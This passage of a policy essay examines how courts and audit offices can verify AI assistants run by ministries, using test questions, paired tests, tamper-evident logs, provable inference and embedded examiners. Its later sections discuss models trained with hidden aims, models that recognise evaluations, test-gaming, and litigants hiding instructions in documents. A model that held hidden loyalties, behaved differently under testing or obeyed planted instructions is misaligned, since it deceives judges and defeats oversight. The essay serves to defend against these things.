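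A court able to run its own system can still lose its engineers in one bad budget year if it depends on an annual grant from the ministry. The American rule that the president must pass on the courts' budget request unchanged gives some protection, and so does the Danish agency's right to go to parliament. A multi-year contract that the court signs itself, with the money already set aside, would protect it more directly.

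### A captured council

The second objection, that a government can capture a judicial council just as it can a ministry, is harder to answer. A captured council with full control of the courts' AI would hold judges' search histories, drafts and stored documents. In Spain, where the council now audits the software, judges rate its independence very low. In Poland and Turkey, governments used the councils against judges.

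A ministry would still not be a safer operator, because a government that has captured the council usually controls the ministry already. Leaving the system with the ministry would let the government control it without having to capture the council. But the objection rules out giving all five jobs to the council, and it counts against arrangements in which the court's leadership is the only check on itself.

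One remedy is to require two approvals for changes to the system's settings, extending the joint check that Hesse applies to access. The supplier proposes a change to the model, the standing instructions or the document store, and it takes effect only if elected representatives of the judges agree. Suppose the ministry wants to remove rulings more than ten years old from the benefits collection because they slow the search. The judges could accept this for rulings on repealed legislation and refuse it for cases that courts still cite. Urgent security updates would need an exception, because waiting for approval could leave the system open to attack, but the supplier should report each one within days.

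Elected judges are a better choice for this than the council's president, because a government would have to win over many voters to replace them. Elections don't guarantee independence, as the justice ministry's victory in Turkey's 2010 council election showed. A country could reduce the risk by letting each branch of the courts elect its own representatives and by publishing every approved change, so that judges who lost the vote could still object.

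Individual judges should also keep some freedom to work without the system. Brazil's exception for commercial subscriptions and Spain's for open sources both allow this, though neither rule was necessarily written to prevent capture. A judge with a second search tool can notice missing rulings even if the council, the ministry and the court president all prefer that she doesn't.

Audit offices have no council, so the equivalent danger is a head whom the government has chosen for loyalty and who could weaken the office's scoring tool without any help from the finance ministry. Audit offices in different countries already review one another's work on request, and those reviews could include the settings of AI systems. Another possibility is to involve several institutions in supervision. Under Portugal's unfinished proposal, the data authority would have brought in the Court of Auditors alongside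 the judicial councils and the prosecutors, so a government would have had to capture several institutions at once to control it.

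## Can an oversight institution verify a system it does not control?

Elected judges can approve or refuse a change to their AI assistant only if they know about it, and a ministry that meant to interfere would not tell them. Courts and auditors therefore need ways to check the system themselves. Six checks are practical today, and four of them need nothing from the supplier beyond ordinary access to the product. Together, the six are fairly good at detecting altered settings and missing documents, but much worse at detecting bias trained into the model.

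### Questions with known answers

The simplest check is a private set of questions whose answers the judges have agreed in advance. Suppose a court writes 300 questions on benefits law, each of which depends on a different ruling, and puts them to its AI research assistant every month. If an update accidentally deletes a random 1% of the 100,000 rulings in the document store, there is a 95% chance that at least one answer will be wrong. If somebody deliberately removes 20 rulings, the chance is only about 6%.

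Comparing lists works better for detecting rulings that someone deliberately removed. The court knows which rulings it has issued, so a clerk can compare its own list with the contents of the store and find all 20 that are missing. This requires the operator to hand over a list of the contents. The comparison also misses rulings that are in the store but never appear in search results, and only asking the system questions would reveal those.

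If the operator can read the logs, the court's test questions stay private only until the court first uses them. The court should replace some of them each month and send them from the accounts judges use for their regular work, so that the operator can't easily tell tests from real use. An operator who can tell the difference could make the system perform better during tests. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and turned on full emissions controls only during them.

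A court can check an assistant against agreed answers only where the law is settled, but paired tests do not need a right answer. The court gives the assistant the same file twice, changing only the name of the party or ministry, and compares the results. If the summary is more cautious about an official's account when she works for a city than when she works for the interior ministry, the judges can ask why without first agreeing on how the case should end. CEPEJ recommends such tests against discrimination, and courts could also use them to check how the assistant treats government bodies.

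Paired tests that change only the office named in a file miss a bias that applies to every case. The state is the respondent in every benefits appeal, so an assistant that favours the state will do so whichever office is named. To check for this bias, the court could rewrite the dispute as one between an insurer and its customer, but different law would then apply, so the answers might differ for good reasons.

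### How many cases does it take?

A court could instead compare its actual rulings in cases where judges used the assistant and cases where they did not. A standard approximation gives the number of cases it needs:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / d²

- n is the number of cases in each of the two groups.
- p is the average share of claimants who win, as a fraction.
- d is the smallest difference between the groups that the court wants to detect, also as a fraction.

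The 16 is rounded from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no difference, and the 0.84 gives the court an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. If half of claimants win, detecting a tilt of 5 percentage points requires 16 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 1,600 cases in each group. The table applies the formula to a small court that decides 400 benefits appeals a year and uses the assistant in a random half of them.

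| Tilt in rulings | Cases per group | Time the court needs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 100 | 6 months |
| 10 points | 400 | 2 years |
| 5 points | 1,600 | 8 years |
| 2 points | 10,000 | 50 years |

A small court can detect only a large tilt by counting its own rulings. Detecting a 5-point tilt would take it about eight years, and by then the law, the judges and the software will all have changed. Detecting the shift of about six points that risk scores produced in Wisconsin and Utah would take roughly 1,100 cases per group, or more than five years. Twenty such courts that pooled their cases could detect a 5-point tilt in about five months, so a judicial council or a national audit office is better placed to do this work. Assigning the assistant to a random half of cases also matters, because judges who choose when to use it may save it for the hardest files.

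Machine-run tests avoid most of this delay. A program can submit two versions of each of 1,600 files to the assistant overnight. Because both versions contain the same facts, the court will often need fewer files than the formula gives. The tests also measure the tilt in the assistant's suggestions directly, which is easier to detect than the tilt in rulings because judges don't adopt every suggestion. If judges adopt a changed suggestion one time in five, a 5-point tilt in the suggestions moves rulings by only one point, and detecting that in real rulings would take 40,000 cases per group.

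But these tests cannot show whether the judges' decisions changed, and they cover only the kinds of file that the court thought to include. Because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, running each file a few times is useful, but running one file 1,600 times shows only how the assistant handles that file. A court that tests every week at the 5% level should also expect two or three false alarms a year even if nobody has changed the system, so it should repeat a failed test with new files before it accuses anyone.

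### Fixed versions, and proof of them

A contract can require the supplier to keep the same version of the system running and to announce every change in advance. The old and new versions would then run side by side for a few weeks so that the court could put the same questions to both. A useful notice includes the setting that will change, who asked for the change and how to reverse it. In Spain, the judicial council would know from these notices when to repeat an audit. CEPEJ wants courts to remain able to return to earlier systems, which would make it easier for a court to refuse a change.

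A notice covers only the changes a supplier admits to. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), users cannot reliably judge from the answers which model wrote them, and a routing service might secretly substitute another model to save money. With the company's prototype, FlashProve, a provider makes a cryptographic commitment to a particular model and can then prove that this model produced a given answer. The proof is a zkSNARK, a short proof that can confirm a calculation without revealing its secret inputs, so in principle the provider need not disclose the model.

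Such proofs take a lot of computation, though much less than they used to. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) reported that the best comparable methods were thousands of times slower than running the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for that prototype.

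A court could wait until the supplier has delivered all its answers, then request proofs for only one in 100. This would add roughly 70% to 95% to the computing bill. If another model had written 5% of the answers, 100 such proofs would give the court a more than 99% chance of detecting the substitution.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that takes less computation. While the model writes, a program records small fingerprints of its internal calculations, which someone else can later use to check whether anyone altered the model or the prompt. The checker presumably needs a copy of the model, so the method is better suited to models that anyone can download than to secret ones.

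*AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that proof of a model's identity could let auditors check whether the model in use is the one that outsiders tested. The proof would not help if a ruling were missing from the document store, since the tested model would still be answering from incomplete documents.

### A log that nobody can quietly edit

For the document store and the other settings, the best evidence is a log of changes that the operator cannot rewrite. Each entry can include a hash of the previous entry, a number computed with the kind of public formula that a checkable lottery for judges would use. If entry 4,000 records that an administrator deleted 12 rulings and somebody later erases it, the hash stored in entry 4,001 will no longer match the entry before it. Recalculating only part of the chain would still leave a mismatch.

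An operator with the only copy of the log could recalculate the whole chain, so the court needs its own record. It could keep one line a day, containing the latest number in the chain. Receiving the full entries as they arise is better, because the court can use the numbers to prove that somebody tampered with the log but not to restore a missing entry. The chain also misses anything that was never logged, such as a change made directly on the server with logging switched off. A gap in the entry times, or a monthly comparison of the logged and actual settings, may reveal such a change.

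The court should keep the log of changes separate from the log of use. CEPEJ refers to an international standard under which organisations record inputs, model decisions, errors and user interactions in detail. Every judge could read the log of changes without harm. The log of use reveals judges' searches, so its entries should be open to the judge concerned. Others should see them only in circumstances set by a rule, such as an appeal claiming that an AI summary misled the court.

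### Another supplier, and cases without AI

A court that doesn't know the right answer can still compare the AI system's answers with those of a second system from another supplier. The comparison is easiest if a program looks only at which rulings each system cites. Suppose judges ask 2,000 research questions a week and the lists of cited rulings differ substantially for 10% of them. Reading those 200 pairs of answers at ten minutes each would take about 33 hours, which few courts can spare. Tracking the rate of disagreement over time is more practical. If the ministry's assistant suddenly starts to omit rulings that the other system finds, and most of those rulings went against the ministry, somebody should read the pairs.

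A second AI system used to check the first shares some of its faults. Both may run on the same underlying model or draw on the same official database, and a government that sets neutrality rules for all its vendors influences both. Using a foreign or locally run model reduces this problem, but the quality is usually somewhat lower.

The remaining check is to handle a random sample of cases without AI. This also catches effects that nobody thought to test for and keeps judges in practice in case the system fails. Small samples of whole rulings reveal little, as the table shows, but a small court can learn much more by checking summaries. A judge picks 100 files at random, reads each in full and then compares it with the assistant's summary. If she finds no serious omissions, the true rate of serious omissions is probably below 3%, since a rate of 3% or more would produce at least one in 100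 files about 95% of the time. With 300 files and no serious omissions, the limit falls to 1%.

At an hour per file, the first sample takes about 100 hours a year, which several judges could share. The sample would still miss an omission confined to one rare type of case. A court worried about, say, appeals by demonstrators should draw a separate sample of those cases.

### Finding a hidden aim

None of these checks reliably finds a preference that somebody trained into the model and appears only in some subjects. Researchers test how well auditors find such preferences by planting a hidden aim and asking people who do not know it to investigate. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring system used in its training. Three of four teams found the aim. The fourth could only question the model,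 while the others also had its training data and its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would rarely admit to. One was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, which is close to what a court might fear from its own government. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with an ordinary chat window and 58.0% with the best tool. On the models whose training made them hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

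These rates probably overstate auditors' abilities in some ways. Ten guesses are generous, the investigator knew there was something to find, and the researchers think planted behaviours may be easier to detect than those that emerge during ordinary training. On the other hand, the investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a current model would presumably do better. Even so, an audit like this that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden loyalty.

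The best tool had the model continue many varied pieces of raw text instead of answering in a chat. Tools that read the model's internal activity did worse, and on the hardest models they scored nearly four points below plain chat. A court negotiating a contract should therefore ask for raw access to the model, which an ordinary chat window does not give. The result also counts against CEPEJ's recommendation that courts use only interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making, a standard that no large language model currently meets in full.

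Access to the weights may be more useful when a ministry has adapted a public model, because the court can compare the two versions. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found that changes in behaviour after further training are concentrated in a narrow part of the difference between the weights, which makes them easier to isolate.

Models can also recognise when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) mixed transcripts of tests with transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at the time, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at it. A court can make tests harder to recognise by using judges' real past questions, with the names changed, instead of neat invented ones. The problem matters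 less for the most common worry, missing rulings, because a model cannot cite a ruling that its search does not return, whether or not it recognises the test.

### Degrees of access

Examiners who want more than outside tests need rights of access, and these come in roughly four degrees.

| Access | What a court's examiner could establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Whether the operator's account is complete and consistent | Whether the system matches the documents |
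| Queries | How the system answers | Why, and whether it answers judges the same way |
| Settings and weights | Whether instructions, store, thresholds and permissions match the log | Most of what the model has learned |
| Residence | How people decide on changes, and which ones they considered | Whatever staff keep from the examiner |

AI companies have tried all four with outside evaluators. The non-profit METR, which assesses advanced models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk that its models might sabotage work. For one review, it received existing internal materials, written answers and interviews with staff. For another, METR (2026) saw an unredacted version of the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Reviewers with this access can find flaws in an argument, but the company selects most of what they read, much as the Department of Homeland Security chose the extracts its inspector general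 received.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is not enough, because many risks depend on the procedures and controls around it and some arise while a company uses it internally before release. The argument also applies to courts, where most of the danger comes from settings that people can change after a test.

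In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, with company laptops, office space and internal tools. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the terms. The company cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

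OpenAI's November 2026 pilot with four assessors limits their access. Transluce has six weeks on site to review the company's alignment tests, and Apollo Research has six people there for four months under defined rules of access. Chief executive Sam Altman had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the pilot does not meet the promise. One of its terms is still worth copying. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the evaluators may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work, so readers can learn what they were not able to examine.

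A judicial council or an audit office could place an examiner in the ministry's computing centre on terms like METR's. It should not copy Anthropic's funding arrangement, in which the company pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government money would be better. For a court's system, however, government money would create a conflict of interest because the government is the party under examination, so the money should come from parliament or the judiciary's own budget. Examiners should also rotate, because they can grow too friendly with the people they work beside.

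### Trade secrets and security

Ministries object that disclosure would help attackers, and suppliers object that it would reveal trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

The trade-secrecy objection is strongest for a vendor's weights and training data, which cost a great deal to produce. It hardly applies to the standing instructions, document store, thresholds and list of administrators. The ministry or its contractor usually sets these, and competitors would gain little from seeing them. They are also the easiest parts to abuse. Poland's justice ministry withheld from the public the source code of its program for randomly assigning judges to cases, although the program had no commercial rivals. CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's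 commission on judicial efficiency, says that courts should have a continuing right to verify algorithms and training data. A vendor can grant this right to an examiner bound by confidentiality without publishing anything.

Security is a better reason for caution about publishing an assistant's standing instructions. CEPEJ warns that parties may hide instructions in their documents to manipulate AI-assisted analysis, and a litigant who has read the assistant's own instructions could probably do this more effectively. Knowing the thresholds of an auditor's scoring tool would likewise help fraudsters. The examiner can see the current instructions, and judges should too, while the public gets a general description. The operator can publish old versions once it has replaced them.

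If GSA's power to test vendors against hidden benchmarks was objectionable, a ministry may raise the same objection when judges reject an AI update after a private test. The judges should then disclose the questions the update failed and replace them with new ones.

Outside examiners also give attackers another target. METR reports that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys to publicly available models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The usual safeguard is to keep the work on the supplier's premises and machines. Anthropic does this with its laptops, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure on-site environment. This protects the supplier's secrets but may let the supplier see what the examiner is looking for, the same problem inspectors general had with departmental networks. An examiner could inspect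 a court's system on the ministry's machines but keep notes, questions and suspicions on a computer that belongs to the court.
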